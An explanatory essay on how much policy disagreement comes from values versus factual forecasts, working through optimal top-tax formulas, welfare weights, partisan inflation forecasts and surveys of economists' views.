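People without expertise may give forecasts they don't believe. Martin might say 60 cents because he opposes the tax and wants the facts to seem to support him. One way to test whether he believes his forecast is to pay him if it turns out to be right.

Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, asked people to forecast American inflation and paid some of them for accuracy. They surveyed 1,000 people in September 2024, before the presidential election, and 1,017 in March 2025, after Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden. About half of the second group had also taken part in the first survey. Everyone received $2 immediately and a second payment a year later. The second payment was a fixed $4 for some people, while others received up to $10, depending on how accurate their forecasts were.

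Among people whose first forecast didn't affect their pay, Republicans expected inflation of 7.3 percent on average before the election and Democrats expected 2.1 percent. After the election, Democrats expected 14.9 percent and Republicans expected prices to fall by 1.6 percent. Among people paid for accuracy, Democrats expected inflation of 6.3 percent on average after the election and Republicans expected prices to fall by 0.6 percent.

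Rholes and Wabitsch compared the two parties' whole range of answers by calculating the total shift needed to make the Democrats' forecasts match the Republicans'. Paying people for accuracy cut this distance by 75 percent before the election and 66 percent after it, or about 70 percent overall. They conclude that most of the partisan gap was "cheap talk", meaning that people were expressing party loyalty rather than reporting what they believed.

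Extreme answers account for much of the gap. After the election, the median forecast without payment for accuracy was 5 percent for Democrats and 1.8 percent for Republicans. With payment, the medians were 4 and 2 percent, so the gap between them shrank by much less than 70 percent. Payment may also have made some people think harder about a question they would otherwise have answered carelessly, and a careless answer is neither a sincere belief nor a show of loyalty.

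Another experiment found that paying people for correct predictions had almost no effect on the gap between the parties. The political scientist Matthew Graham asked more than 2,800 Americans in April and May 2025 to predict economic growth, unemployment and inflation, and offered some of them $2 for a correct answer. People who could win the bonus spent longer on the questions and were more likely to look things up. But Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reports that the gap was 0.44 standard deviations without the bonus and 0.38 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

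Graham offered less money and asked about more than inflation, which may explain why the results differ. Rholes and Wabitsch also cite an earlier study in which payment reduced partisan differences over facts such as gun sales and unemployment by about a third. So some apparent disagreements about facts are partly insincere, but the insincere share seems to vary a lot with the question. If Martin raised his forecast from 60 to 75 cents when offered a bet, Ruth would learn that they disagreed less about the facts than she had thought. He would still vote no, because his weight of 1.1 requires a forecast of at least 91 cents.

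### How values enter a forecast

A sincere and competent forecaster still has to decide what to measure. Most of the estimates for the 2025 bill measured its effect on gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces for sale or through its government. If a parent uses the child benefit to work fewer hours, GDP falls, and the forecast shows that loss but not the extra time the parent spends at home. Someone who values that time could accept the forecast as accurate but object that it measures the wrong thing.

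The choice of date matters too. According to McBride, the Budget Lab expected the House version of the bill to make the economy 0.6 percent larger by 2027, 0.1 percent smaller by 2034 and 2.9 percent smaller by 2054. A forecaster could make the bill look good or bad by reporting only the first figure or only the last. Choosing between them involves judging how much the interests of people in 2054 should count.

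Values can also affect how much evidence a forecaster requires before stating a conclusion. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that the evidence needed depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

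Suppose a minister wants a yes or no on the tax increase, and an adviser is 65 percent confident that it would do more good than harm. If the adviser thinks wrongly raising the tax would be as bad as wrongly leaving it alone, anything over 50 percent is enough, and the answer is yes. If the adviser thinks wrongly raising it would be three times as bad, the adviser must be more than 75 percent confident, because at 75 percent the 25 percent chance of the worse mistake balances the 75 percent chance of the other. The same evidence then leads the adviser to answer no.

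Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. The adviser could tell the minister that 65, 80 and 95 cents are equally likely. Ruth and Martin could then each apply their own weights to the average of 80 cents, and Ruth would vote yes and Martin no. If Ruth especially wanted to avoid doing harm, she could use the lowest figure, 65 cents, instead. By her weight, a dollar of cost would then buy only 98 cents' worth of good, so she would vote no.

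Rudner anticipated this reply. He pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability of 65 percent has accepted that the probability is 65 percent, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. The Joint Committee's staff face a similar decision when they choose which models to include in their average. But reporting a probability leaves less room for the forecaster's values than giving a yes or no answer, because a small error in a probability usually does less damage than a wrong answer. The staff can also publish each model's result separately, so that Ruth and Martin can see whether their votes depend on which model they trust.

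## How value weights determine the best tax rate

Ruth and Martin have been arguing about whether to raise the top tax rate from 40 to 45 percent. Economists also have a formula for the best top rate, given a forecast and a set of weights. The formula represents the forecast and the weights separately, so we can use it to work out how much of a disagreement about the rate comes from each.

Calculating the best tax rate requires three numbers. The first, g, is the welfare weight on top earners, or the value placed on one more dollar for them relative to a dollar of public money. If the government spends each public dollar on child benefits, g is 1 divided by the weight placed on the families' dollars, which gives 0.67 for Ruth's weight of 1.5 and 0.91 for Martin's weight of 1.1.

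The second number, e, is the elasticity of taxable income, which is the percentage by which reported income rises when the share of each extra dollar kept after tax rises by one percent. The third, a, describes how far top incomes extend above the threshold where the top rate starts. It is the average income of people in the top bracket divided by the average amount by which their incomes exceed the threshold.

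### Three effects of a small tax rise

In *Derivations of Optimal Tax Formulas*, the economists Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez (2011) find the best rate by imagining a very small tax rise and adding up its effects. They do this for every level of income, but the top bracket is the simplest case.

Suppose the top bracket starts at $400,000 and people in it earn $1.2 million on average, which was roughly true of the top 1 percent of American taxpayers in 2007. They exceed the threshold by $800,000 on average, so a is 1.2 ÷ 0.8 = 1.5. Suppose also that e is 0.25, and that the government raises the top rate from 40 to 41 percent. For the average top earner, the effects are:

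- Revenue gained. If nobody changed their behaviour, the government would collect another 1 percent of $800,000, or $8,000.
- Revenue lost as behaviour changes. Top earners now keep 59 cents of each extra dollar instead of 60, which is about 1.7 percent less. With an elasticity of 0.25, their reported income falls by about 0.4 percent, or $5,000. The government was collecting 40 percent of that, so it loses $2,000.
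- Welfare lost by top earners. The average top earner is $8,000 worse off, which counts as 8,000 × g.

The $5,000 of income that disappears adds almost nothing to the top earner's loss, because people who cut back after a tiny tax rise give up only earnings that were barely worth the effort.

The government therefore gains $6,000 while the top earner loses $8,000, or 75 cents gained for each dollar lost. The rise is worth making under Ruth's weight, which counts the loss as $5,333, but not under Martin's, which counts it as $7,273.

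With these figures, the number of cents that reach families at a 40 percent rate is 100 minus 100 times the elasticity. Ruth's original forecast of 80 cents therefore implies an elasticity of 0.2, and Martin's forecast of 60 cents implies one of 0.4.

Each further rise brings in less. The government loses more tax on every dollar that people stop reporting, and one percentage point is a larger proportion of what they still keep. If t is the tax rate, the revenue lost is a × e × t/(1 − t) for each dollar of revenue gained. At the best rate, what is left of the dollar is worth exactly as much as the top earner's loss:

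1 − a × e × t/(1 − t) = g

Moving g to the left and dividing by a × e gives

t/(1 − t) = (1 − g)/(a × e)

and solving for t gives the formula:

t = (1 − g)/(1 − g + a × e)

With an elasticity of 0.25, Ruth's best rate is 47 percent. At that rate, another dollar from top earners would bring families only 67 cents, and she thinks the government should stop raising the rate there. Martin's best rate is 20 percent, so he should want a large tax cut.

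### Changing the facts and changing the weights

The table gives the best top rate, in percent, for several weights and elasticities, with a equal to 1.5 throughout.

| Weight on top earners (g) | e = 0.25 | e = 0.57 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 54 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 37 | 25 |
| 0.67 (Ruth) | 47 | 28 | 18 |
| 0.91 (Martin) | 20 | 10 | 6 |

Evidence can justify moving along a row, because that changes only the estimate of how strongly top earners respond to tax (the elasticity), while moving down a column changes only the weight. The two moves can change the best rate by similar amounts. Starting from the 73 percent in the top left, raising the elasticity to 0.57 lowers the rate by 19 points, and raising the weight to 0.5 instead lowers it by 16.

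People can also arrive at nearly the same rate for different reasons. Someone who gives top earners no weight and thinks the elasticity is 0.57 will want 54 percent. Someone who gives them a weight of 0.5 and thinks the elasticity is 0.25 will want 57 percent. They could campaign together, but they might stop if new research led them to agree that the elasticity is 0.25, because the first would then want 73 percent and the second would still want 57 percent.

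The value of *a* is also a factual matter, and it differs between countries. *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017) estimates it at about 3.2 for the Netherlands, where less of top earners' income lies far above the threshold. With no weight on top earners and an elasticity of 0.25, the best top rate would be 56 percent in the Netherlands and 73 percent in the United States. A Dutch and an American voter with the same values could therefore favor different top rates for their own countries.

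Economists have not agreed on a precise value for the elasticity. *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy* (Lockwood and Weinzierl, 2016) reports that a 2012 survey by Saez, Joel Slemrod and Seth Giertz put the best available estimates between 0.12 and 0.40. Ruth's best rate is 65 percent at the low end of that range and 36 percent at the high end, so whether she supports a rise from 40 percent depends on the elasticity. Martin's best rate falls from 34 percent to 13 percent over the same range, so he would oppose the rise at any elasticity within it. He would support the rise only if the elasticity were below about 0.09.

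The elasticity also depends partly on the tax law. Jonathan Gruber and Saez estimated in 2002 that the elasticity for high earners was 0.57 for taxable income but only 0.17 for income before deductions. Much of the response therefore came from claiming deductions rather than earning less. For someone with a g of zero, abolishing the deductions could raise the best rate from 54 to 80 percent. Some deductions, such as those for gifts to charity, do some good, so whether to abolish them is partly another question about values.

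### A ceiling that most people should accept

The top row of the table gives the rates that raise the most revenue. With an elasticity of 0.25, that rate is 73 percent. If the rate were already 80 percent, each further dollar taken from top earners would reduce revenue by 50 cents, because they would report so much less income. Cutting the rate would then leave top earners better off and give the government more to spend on children.

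People who accept the estimates of a and e, and whose g is zero or more, should therefore reject 80 percent, even if they disagree about how much a top earner's dollar is worth. This is one of the few places where the theory settles something for people with very different values.

A person could avoid the conclusion by giving a top earner's gain a negative weight, which means treating it as bad in itself. A weight of −0.5 gives a best rate of exactly 80 percent. Someone might choose a negative weight out of envy, or because they value equality for its own sake and so think that burning the rich person's money would improve policy B in one respect.

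Other people might favour very high rates because they think concentrated wealth corrupts democracy, or that lavish spending by some makes others feel poorer. Jacobs and colleagues point out that such motives can make a weight look lower than it is. Both beliefs are about harm to third parties, so evidence bears on them, and someone who held them could still wish top earners well.

### Where a weight comes from

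Ruth's weight of 0.67 has so far been an assumption. But if she judges policies by how well people's lives go, her weight should follow from her view of what money does for people. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, as in the column of logarithms used earlier to compare policies A, B and C. In a calculation quoted by Lockwood and Weinzierl, Diamond and Saez apply this assumption to American incomes in 2007. They find that an extra dollar was worth 3.9 percent as much to the average member of the top 1 percent, with $1,364,000 a year, as to the median family, with $52,700.

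A weight of about 0.04 lowers the best rate by only about one point, from 73 to 72 percent. Ruth's weight is about seventeen times as large. She might think that the value of money falls much more slowly as people get richer than economists assume, which is at least partly a factual matter. She might also think, without having noticed, that high earners have some claim to what they earn. Either way, she now has to explain why her weight is so high, which she could avoid when she was just saying that the rich should pay more.

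### Inferring the weights from the tax rate

The formula also works in reverse. Given a tax rate and an elasticity, it gives the weight that would make that rate the best one:

g = 1 − a × e × t/(1 − t)

In 2011, Diamond and Saez calculated that top earners in the United States faced a combined tax rate of 42.5 percent. With an elasticity of 0.25, that rate is best only if the weight g is about 0.72. The implied weight falls to 0.37 with an elasticity of 0.57, and to −0.11 with an elasticity of 1. The same tax law could therefore come from legislators who care a good deal about top earners and think taxes hardly change their reported income, or from legislators who want top earners to be poorer and think taxes change it a lot. We can't infer the legislators' values from the law without knowing what they believed about the facts.

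Lockwood and Weinzierl made this kind of inference for every income level in each year from 1979 to 2010. Assuming an elasticity of 0.3, they found that the weight on the top 1 percent was above 0.6 in 1990, 2000 and 2010, where 1 is the population average. Even with an elasticity of 0.6, the weight was above 0.4 in 2010. These weights are far higher than the near-zero weights economists usually assume.

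The inferred weight on high earners was much lower in 1980, before a 1986 reform cut the top rate on earnings from 50 to 28 percent. Lockwood and Weinzierl suggest that Americans' values may have hardly changed and that the older tax code may just have reflected them poorly, although Americans may instead have come to give high earners more weight in those few years.

They describe the puzzle as a "trilemma", because at most two of the following can be true:

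- The inferred weights reflect what the public values.
- The public's idea of how strongly people respond to taxes is close to economists' estimates.
- The public gives very little weight to an extra dollar for the highest earners.

Polls may be weak evidence against the first. A large majority of Americans say that high earners should pay more, and only a minority think that officials care about ordinary citizens' concerns, but a survey by Lockwood and Weinzierl suggests that such answers may depend on what information people see before answering. Lockwood and Weinzierl also found no data on what the public believes the elasticity is, so they could not say which of the three to give up.

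The choice of weights also changes estimates of the harm done by unequal income growth. Lockwood and Weinzierl used the weights inferred from the years after 1986 and estimated that this harm equaled 4.3 percent of all the growth between 1980 and 2010. Their estimate was three times as large with the weights from before 1986.

### Parties that share a forecaster

Inferring values from policy would be easier if all policymakers worked from the same forecast. Dutch politicians come close to doing so. Before every national election since 1986, a government institute called the CPB has estimated how the parties' plans would affect the budget, the economy and the distribution of income. Parties voluntarily submit detailed plans, and politicians cite the estimates against each other in debates. According to Jacobs and colleagues, politicians and the media both regard the CPB as the most important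 non-partisan judge of the plans' economic effects.

Jacobs and colleagues took the plans that four parties submitted for the 2002 election and worked out the weights that would make each plan the best one. From left to right, the parties were the Socialist Party, the Labour Party, the Christian Democrats and the VVD, a pro-market party. The researchers used the CPB's own figures for the elasticities, which the parties also had at the time.

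As expected, all four parties gave more weight to the poor than to the rich, and the two left-wing parties gave the poor more and the rich less than the two right-wing parties did. But all four gave the most weight to people on middle incomes, more than to the working poor. The existing tax system already had this pattern. It also implied a slightly negative weight on the highest earners, because its top rate was slightly above the rate that would raise the most revenue. Labour and the Socialists would have made this weight more negative, while the VVD proposed cutting the top rate by three percentage points.

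The parties also differed much less than their speeches suggested. Jacobs and colleagues measured how much each party's plan changed the spread of weights implied by the existing system. The Labour and VVD plans changed it by 2 to 3 percent, the Christian Democrats' plan by 5 percent, and the Socialists' plan, which included a 72 percent rate on incomes above €213,358, by 14 percent.

A party's leaders might have privately doubted the CPB's elasticities, so Jacobs and colleagues repeated the exercise with every elasticity 50 percent higher and then 50 percent lower. The high weight on middle incomes remained in both cases. The negative weight at the top disappeared when the elasticities were lower, so it may reflect a belief that top earners barely respond to tax rather than a wish to harm them.

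Jacobs and colleagues call their results "political weights" rather than welfare weights, and warn that they also reflect attempts to win votes and to influence who forms the government. Many voters have middle incomes, and every Dutch party needs coalition partners, so parties with quite different values have reasons to favour middle earners and stay close to the existing system. The results therefore don't show that Dutch politicians all have much the same values.

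Some of the weights probably don't reflect a party's values. The Socialists proposed a child subsidy that would halve at an income of €45,000 and stop at €90,000. The cut-off at €90,000 produces a spike in the weights, which would mean the party cared far more about families just below that income than about families just above it. It is much more likely that the party chose €90,000 because it is a round number.

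The CPB continued the practice before the October 2025 election, when it analysed ten parties' plans, according to DutchNews.nl's *How do Dutch political parties aim to boost spending on defence?* (2025). The Christian Democrats proposed a 51 percent tax rate on earnings over €70,000 from 2030, and a joint list of Labour and the Greens proposed an income tax with five rates and a broad wealth tax. The CPB calculated that most plans would raise the typical household's spending power by about 1 percent, while the joint list's plan would raise it by 2.3 percent. Only the VVD's plan would increase poverty.

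Voters could use these figures without settling disputes about forecasting, and the CPB leaves them to decide whether less poverty is worth a higher tax on earnings. But this depends on the parties submitting their plans. The far-right PVV has always refused, and the Socialists were not among the ten parties in 2025.

DutchNews.nl also warns that much of what the parties propose is lost in coalition talks. Jacobs and colleagues report that 92 percent of the measures in the coalition agreement for 2012 to 2017 had appeared in election manifestos. Both claims can be true, because a government can take nearly all its policies from manifestos and still leave out most of what they contain.

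### When top earners affect everyone else's income

The formula assumes that when top earners work less, nobody else's pay changes. *Taxing Top Incomes in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2022) drops this assumption. Economic growth depends on new ideas, and any number of firms can use an idea at once, unlike a machine or an hour of work. If high taxes discourage an entrepreneur from developing a better way to run shops, shoppers and workers lose too. The government can subsidise laboratories, but it can't easily subsidise this kind of innovation. Walmart, for example, reported no spending on research and development in 2018.

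Jones considers raising the American top tax rate from 50 to 75 percent. This would bring in about 2.5 percent of national income if nobody changed their behaviour. In Jones's main calculation, it would lower income per person by around 7 percent in the long run. Giving all the revenue to the poorer half of the population would raise their incomes by only 5 percent, so they would still be worse off.

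When Jones ignores innovation, the tax rate that raises the most revenue is 91 percent. Taking innovation into account lowers it to 65 percent. But the best rate for ordinary workers is only 9 percent, because they care about their wages as well as what the government can give them. With other plausible assumptions, this last figure ranges from −26 percent (a subsidy) to 50 percent.

If Jones is right, someone who cares only about workers should no longer just choose the rate that raises the most revenue. They might want a rate of 91 percent or 9 percent, depending on a factual question about innovation. That range is wider than the range of rates in any column of the table above, where the elasticity stays fixed and the weight rises from 0 to 0.91.

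The evidence on that question is mixed. Jones cites work by Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues finding that the most productive inventors responded strongly to top tax rates, with elasticities of 0.8 or 0.9, while ordinary inventors responded much less. Alexander Bell and colleagues argue that taxes on top incomes have little effect on who becomes an inventor, because most inventors never earn enough to pay them. Jones acknowledges that high taxes might even encourage innovation by making hedge funds less attractive to talented people. Jones also says the calculation isn't meant to estimate the best top rate, because it leaves out many other considerations. The 9 percent figure is therefore better evidence that the simple formula omits something important than that the rate should be 9 percent.

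### How far the top incomes stretch

Gregory Mankiw, Matthew Weinzierl and Danny Yagan raised a more technical objection in 2009. They drew on a well-known result that the tax rate on the last dollar of the highest income should be zero. Raising that rate discourages the top earner from earning that dollar but collects no extra tax from anyone else, because nobody earns more. They concluded that tax rates might need to fall as incomes approach the top.

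The result holds for one person. Diamond and Saez reply that a government has to set its tax rates before it knows what the highest income will be, so it should plan for the incomes it expects, and the original formula then applies. Even among the 400 Americans with the highest incomes in 2007, the average income was about two and a half times the lowest, which puts the value of a at about 1.67. With an elasticity of 0.25 and no weight on top earners, the best rate for that group would be 71 percent rather than 73.

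Mankiw and his co-authors also doubted that a stays near 1.5. If very high incomes were rarer than Diamond and Saez believed, a would keep rising with income and the best rate would keep falling. They had looked at wages in a household survey and could not tell which pattern fitted better. Diamond and Saez answered that the survey data covered only earnings between $80,000 and $150,000, and that tax returns show that a is steady from about $300,000 upwards. Their answer seems convincing, and better data could decide the point without either side changing its values.

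### Weights for people who care where income came from

Martin has a deeper objection if he believes people have a right to what they earn. The usual weights depend only on how much money people have, not on how they got it. Such weights can even justify a special tax on tall people, who earn more on average.

Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva proposed a way around this in 2016. They let a person's weight depend on anything that seems relevant to fairness, such as whether the income came from effort or luck, or how much tax the person already pays. The new weights replace the old ones in the same tax formulas. Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.8 to a dollar that a top earner worked for and zero to a dollar that came from luck, and the elasticity is 0.25. If half of top incomes came from work and half from luck, the average weight would be 0.4 and the best rate would be 62 percent. If research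 showed that all of it came from work, the average weight would be 0.8 and the best rate would be 35 percent. So for someone who cares whether income is deserved, evidence about how people get rich can change the weight itself.

The drawback of this flexibility is that almost any tax rate can be justified by some set of weights. In *Optimal Labor Income Taxation*, Piketty and Saez (2012) similarly object that theories that leave the weights open are too general to give practical advice in most cases. They call for theories of justice that specify how to set the weights, and they stress that neither theory nor data alone can settle the political debate about taxing earnings.

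A weight also may not be able to express Martin's view, because g compares two uses of a dollar, and their relative value depends on circumstances. If he counts a top earner's dollar as worth as much as a public dollar, g is 1 and the formula gives a top rate of zero, which may seem to be what he wants. In a famine, though, public money might save lives. A top earner's dollar would then be worth only a small fraction of a public one, and the formula would recommend a high tax.

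Ruth could ask Martin whether he would accept the tax in that case. If he says no, he really is refusing the trade, and no ordinary weight will represent his view. If he says yes, he does weigh earners' claims against other people's needs, and she can ask how severe the need has to be.

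## How much policy disagreement comes from values

The American economist Milton Friedman thought that people like Ruth and Martin disagree mainly about forecasts. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1966), first published in 1953, he suggested that disinterested citizens in the Western world, and especially in the United States, differ over economic policy mostly because they predict different consequences. He thought progress in economics could in principle remove those differences, but not differences in basic values, "about which men can ultimately only fight".

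Friedman's main example was the minimum wage. He thought that supporters and opponents both want everyone to earn a living wage. Supporters predict that a legal minimum will raise low wages without putting many people out of work, and opponents predict that it will destroy enough jobs to make poverty worse. He granted that people who agreed about the economic effects might still disagree about the political or social ones, but he expected agreement on the economics to bring them much closer.

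The example is less purely factual than he suggested. Suppose everyone agrees that a higher minimum wage would give twenty workers an extra $1,000 a year each and eliminate another worker's $15,000-a-year job. Someone who adds up dollars will support it, because the twenty gain $20,000 in total. Someone who gives priority to the worst off may oppose it. Both want a living wage for all, but they weigh the gains and losses differently.

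Friedman did add that his claim was itself a factual one, for evidence to confirm or refute.

### A survey of 134 economists

Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, tested the claim on people who know the evidence well. In the summer of 1996 they sent questionnaires to specialists at 40 leading American research universities. They heard back from 65 labour economists, who study work and wages (a 39 percent response rate), and 69 public economists, who study taxes and government spending (66 percent).

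The labour economists rated six policy proposals and the public economists seven, on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly favour). One proposal, which both groups rated, resembles Ruth's. It would raise welfare payments to poor families with children and pay for this by raising all income tax rates in proportion. Labour economists gave it an average rating of 39, but a quarter of them gave it 10 or less and another quarter gave it 56 or more. Only one of the 13 proposals, a 25-cent rise in the gasoline tax, had at least three-quarters of the economists on the same side.

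The economists also estimated relevant quantities, or "parameters", such as how strongly men's working hours respond to pay. Four further questions asked about values:

- whether the government should redistribute more or less income than it does now
- the same question, assuming that redistribution would not affect anyone's incentives
- whether policy should give more weight to equity or to efficiency
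- whether it should give more weight to individual or to social responsibility

Fuchs and colleagues first calculated correlations between the answers. A correlation of 0 means two sets of answers have no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means either predicts the other perfectly. Ignoring the signs, the median correlation between a values answer and a policy rating was 0.53 for labour economists and 0.35 for public economists. The median correlation between a parameter estimate and a policy rating was only 0.18 for labour economists and 0.13 for public economists. It was hardly higher for pairs that economic theory connects, such as estimates of how many jobs a minimum wage destroys and ratings of whether to raise it.

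They then ran regressions, which find the formula that best predicts one answer from others and show how much of the variation between people that formula accounts for. For each proposal, they ran one regression using only the parameter estimates that seemed relevant, one using only a single score combining the four values answers, and one using both. For some of the proposals, the table shows the percentage of variation in the ratings that each regression accounted for.

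| Proposal | Group | Estimates only | Values only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | Labour | 3 | 51 | 51 |
| Raise benefits for poor families | Labour | 4 | 47 | 51 |
| Raise benefits for poor families | Public | 12 | 46 | 49 |
| End a federal affirmative action programme | Labour | 20 | 28 | 36 |
| Expand tax-favoured retirement accounts | Public | 18 | 19 | 31 |
| Shift school funding from local to state government | Public | 24 | 11 | 27 |

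The first row counts directly against Friedman, because the minimum wage was his own example. Labour economists' estimates of how many teenagers would lose their jobs hardly predicted whether they wanted to raise the minimum from $4.25 to $5.15 an hour. Their values accounted for half the variation in support. An earlier survey by Robert Whaples found that labour economists who expected larger job losses were less supportive, but he did not take their values into account.

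School funding fits Friedman's claim better. The public economists who expected state funding to raise test scores tended to favour it, and their values mattered less. This may be because moving school budgets from one level of government to another isn't obviously a left-wing or right-wing idea.

Economists who agreed on a parameter did not always agree on policy either. Half the labour economists put the effect of unions on wages between 10 and 15 percent. Fuchs and colleagues credit this agreement to the economist H. Gregg Lewis, who spent years reconciling conflicting studies. Yet the same labour economists were sharply divided over a proposal to make unions easier to form. They also disagreed about whether unions make companies more productive. Those who thought so were somewhat more favourable to the proposal, but values accounted for far more of the division.

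Much of the disagreement remains unexplained. On average, values and estimates together accounted for 38 percent of the variation among labour economists and 27 percent among public economists.

### Whether the values questions measured values

Asking whether the government should redistribute more than it does now is close to asking about a policy. An economist who thinks taxes do great damage might answer no while caring about the poor as much as a colleague who answers yes. In an earlier version of the study, *Why Do Economists Disagree About Policy?* (1997), Fuchs and colleagues acknowledged that one could describe the answers as "meta" policy preferences. If that is all they are, the regressions show only that people who favor redistribution in general also favor particular redistributive policies.

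Fuchs and colleagues were not persuaded by this interpretation, though they found it hard to devise a test. They pointed out that the values answers correlated more strongly with the policy ratings than those ratings did with one another. Among labour economists, for example, the median correlations were 0.53 and 0.39. But a general political leaning would produce the same pattern. Suppose every rating correlates at 0.6 with a person's leaning and otherwise depends on considerations specific to that proposal. Two ratings would then correlate with each other at only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

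The question that assumes redistribution has no effect on incentives gives better evidence, because beliefs about how much taxes discourage work should not affect the answer. The average answer was higher than on the ordinary question, rising from 53 to 71 among public economists and from 56 to 69 among labour economists, so the ordinary question had partly measured concern about lost efficiency. But the economists still disagreed, with a quarter of the labour economists answering 53 or less, close to leaving redistribution as it is, and another quarter answering 92 or more.

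Even these answers may partly reflect predictions about a policy's effects. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that someone's view of redistribution could depend on how they think it affects crime, family stability or political harmony, none of which the survey asked about.

Economists could also interpret the parameter questions differently. When asked how much of the country's wealth the richest 1 percent own, some may have counted pensions and others not. Such differences add noise to the estimates and weaken their correlation with policy views. But noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because it would have to make up almost nine-tenths of the variation in the estimates to shrink a true correlation of 0.53 to 0.18 on its own. Fuchs and colleagues checked one parameter, the response of men's working hours to pay, and found that differing interpretations would account for less than a fifth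 of the variation.

### Economists who agree and still lean left or right

Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, reported much more agreement. Each week, the University of Chicago's business school had been sending a statement on a topical question to a panel of economists from seven top American departments. Across 80 statements, only 6 percent of the answers contradicted the panel's prevailing view. Contradictions were especially rare on questions with a lot of published research. Gordon and Dahl also looked at the statements most likely to divide people who trust markets from people who worry about fairness or market failure, and found no sign of two camps.

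Gordon and Dahl defined consensus generously. Forty-one percent of the panel were uncertain whether the Federal Reserve's new policies would add at least 1 percent to growth in 2012, and 54 percent disagreed that they would. This counted as consensus because nobody agreed.

They also quote predictions, whereas Fuchs and colleagues asked what the government should do, so the two results are compatible. Fuchs and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 464 economists that found considerable consensus overall but a nearly even split on its seven plain "should" questions. A survey of 50 leading health economists likewise found small disagreements about facts and large ones about policy, and the disagreements about facts did not help explain those about policy.

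In *Mapping Economists' Belief Spaces Using Survey Data*, the sociologist Tod Van Gunten disputes the claim that economists have no ideological divisions. He used surveys of American Economic Association members from 2000 and 2011 to find the single scale that best summarised their opinions on 33 propositions. The scale ran from favouring free markets to favouring government intervention, and it accounted for about a third of the variation. He and his colleagues had earlier found a weaker version of it in the panel that Gordon and Dahl used. So economists may agree on most questions and still tend to divide along political lines when they disagree.

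Van Gunten's scale combines value judgements with forecasts. Of the 50 economists nearest the free-market end in 2011, 92 percent denied that incomes should be more equal, and all agreed that a minimum wage raises unemployment among young and unskilled workers. Of the 50 nearest the other end, 94 percent wanted more equal incomes, and 84 percent denied that a minimum wage has this effect. Neither opinion follows from the other, since someone could want more equal incomes and think the minimum wage is a bad way to achieve them. Few of the economists near either end held that combination.

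More recent surveys don't resolve the matter. Van Gunten reports that the latest results from the same series, published in 2021, show even more consensus, but he finds no sign that economists' opinions have become less ideological since the 1970s. Javdani (2025), in *Engendering Pluralism in Economics*, analysed survey answers from 2,425 economists in 19 countries, collected in 2017 and 2018, and found that their views often did not fit neatly on a scale from conservative to progressive. Women were more likely than men to support government intervention and to identify with the left. Accounting for political ideology reduced many of the differences between men's and women's views but did not remove them.

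The same survey included an experiment that participants did not know about. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, asked them to judge 15 statements by prominent economists and randomly varied the name shown beside each one. Replacing a mainstream economist's name with that of someone less mainstream lowered agreement by 7.3 percent on average, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Yet 82 percent of participants said people should judge a statement only by its content.

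Removing the name lowered agreement even more, by 11.3 percent. If economists were reacting only to the politics of the source, an unwelcome name should have lowered agreement more than no name. So some of the effect is probably deference to famous people, as Javdani and Chang conclude. Someone who defers this way may not have been influenced by values, but hasn't examined the evidence either.

### What citizens disagree about

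Friedman was writing about citizens, and economists may not be typical of them. Some political researchers argue, much as he did, that on the issues American voters consider most important, most people agree about which ends are desirable and disagree about which policies would achieve them. People may not notice that they share these ends. If Ruth thinks it obvious that the payment would lift children out of poverty, she may assume that Martin knows it too and conclude that he doesn't care about poor children.

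One way to test the argument is with conditional surveys, which ask people for their view of a policy and then whether they would keep that view if they believed their preferred option would have a specific bad effect. In one such survey, about a third of all respondents changed their position given the hypothetical. But roughly a third of those who started with the strongest opinions became even more committed to them.

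A respondent who changes position must have been relying at least partly on a forecast. People who do not change are harder to interpret. Suppose Martin says he would still oppose the tax if 85 cents of every dollar reached families. He might believe that people have a right to their earnings, or he might just need 91 cents to reach them, as he would with a weight of 1.1. A survey would have to ask him about several figures to find out. Respondents may also refuse to imagine something they consider absurd, or resent the question, which might explain why some became more committed.

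Evidence on taxes suggests a larger role for values. The Fiscal Times quotes the economist Stefanie Stantcheva as saying that Americans' support for tax policies is most strongly correlated with their views on fairness and the benefits of redistribution, followed by their views on government, with efficiency playing "a more minor role". But views on the benefits of redistribution probably depend partly on what people think it achieves, so this result doesn't cleanly separate values from forecasts either.

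Researchers can measure what people want separately from which policies they support. *Beliefs about inequality and the nature of support for redistribution* (Henkel, Fehr and colleagues, 2025) classified a broadly representative sample of Swiss people by their preferences about how to distribute money, at the time of a vote on a highly redistributive proposal. Most were averse to inequality, but a sizeable group was altruistic instead. People in these two groups could both want to help the poor and still disagree about a policy that makes incomes more equal but lowers the total.

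People can share ends but differ in the values that matter for a tradeoff, which are how much weight they give each end. Nearly everyone would like fewer poor children and lower taxes. Ruth and Martin disagree about how much of one to give up for the other, but they could give identical answers to a survey that asked only whether each was desirable.

### What a correlation leaves open

If people's values and policy views are correlated, their values may have led them directly to the policies, but may also have influenced their forecasts of what those policies would do. Friedman himself warned that both experts and laymen are tempted to fit factual conclusions to what they already want. Javdani and Chang cite research by Zubin Jelveh and colleagues, who found that economists' political leanings are correlated with the size of the elasticities they publish. This correlation could reflect bias,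 which Borjas and Breznau thought they had also found among researchers studying immigration. If so, some disagreements that look factual began as disagreements about values.

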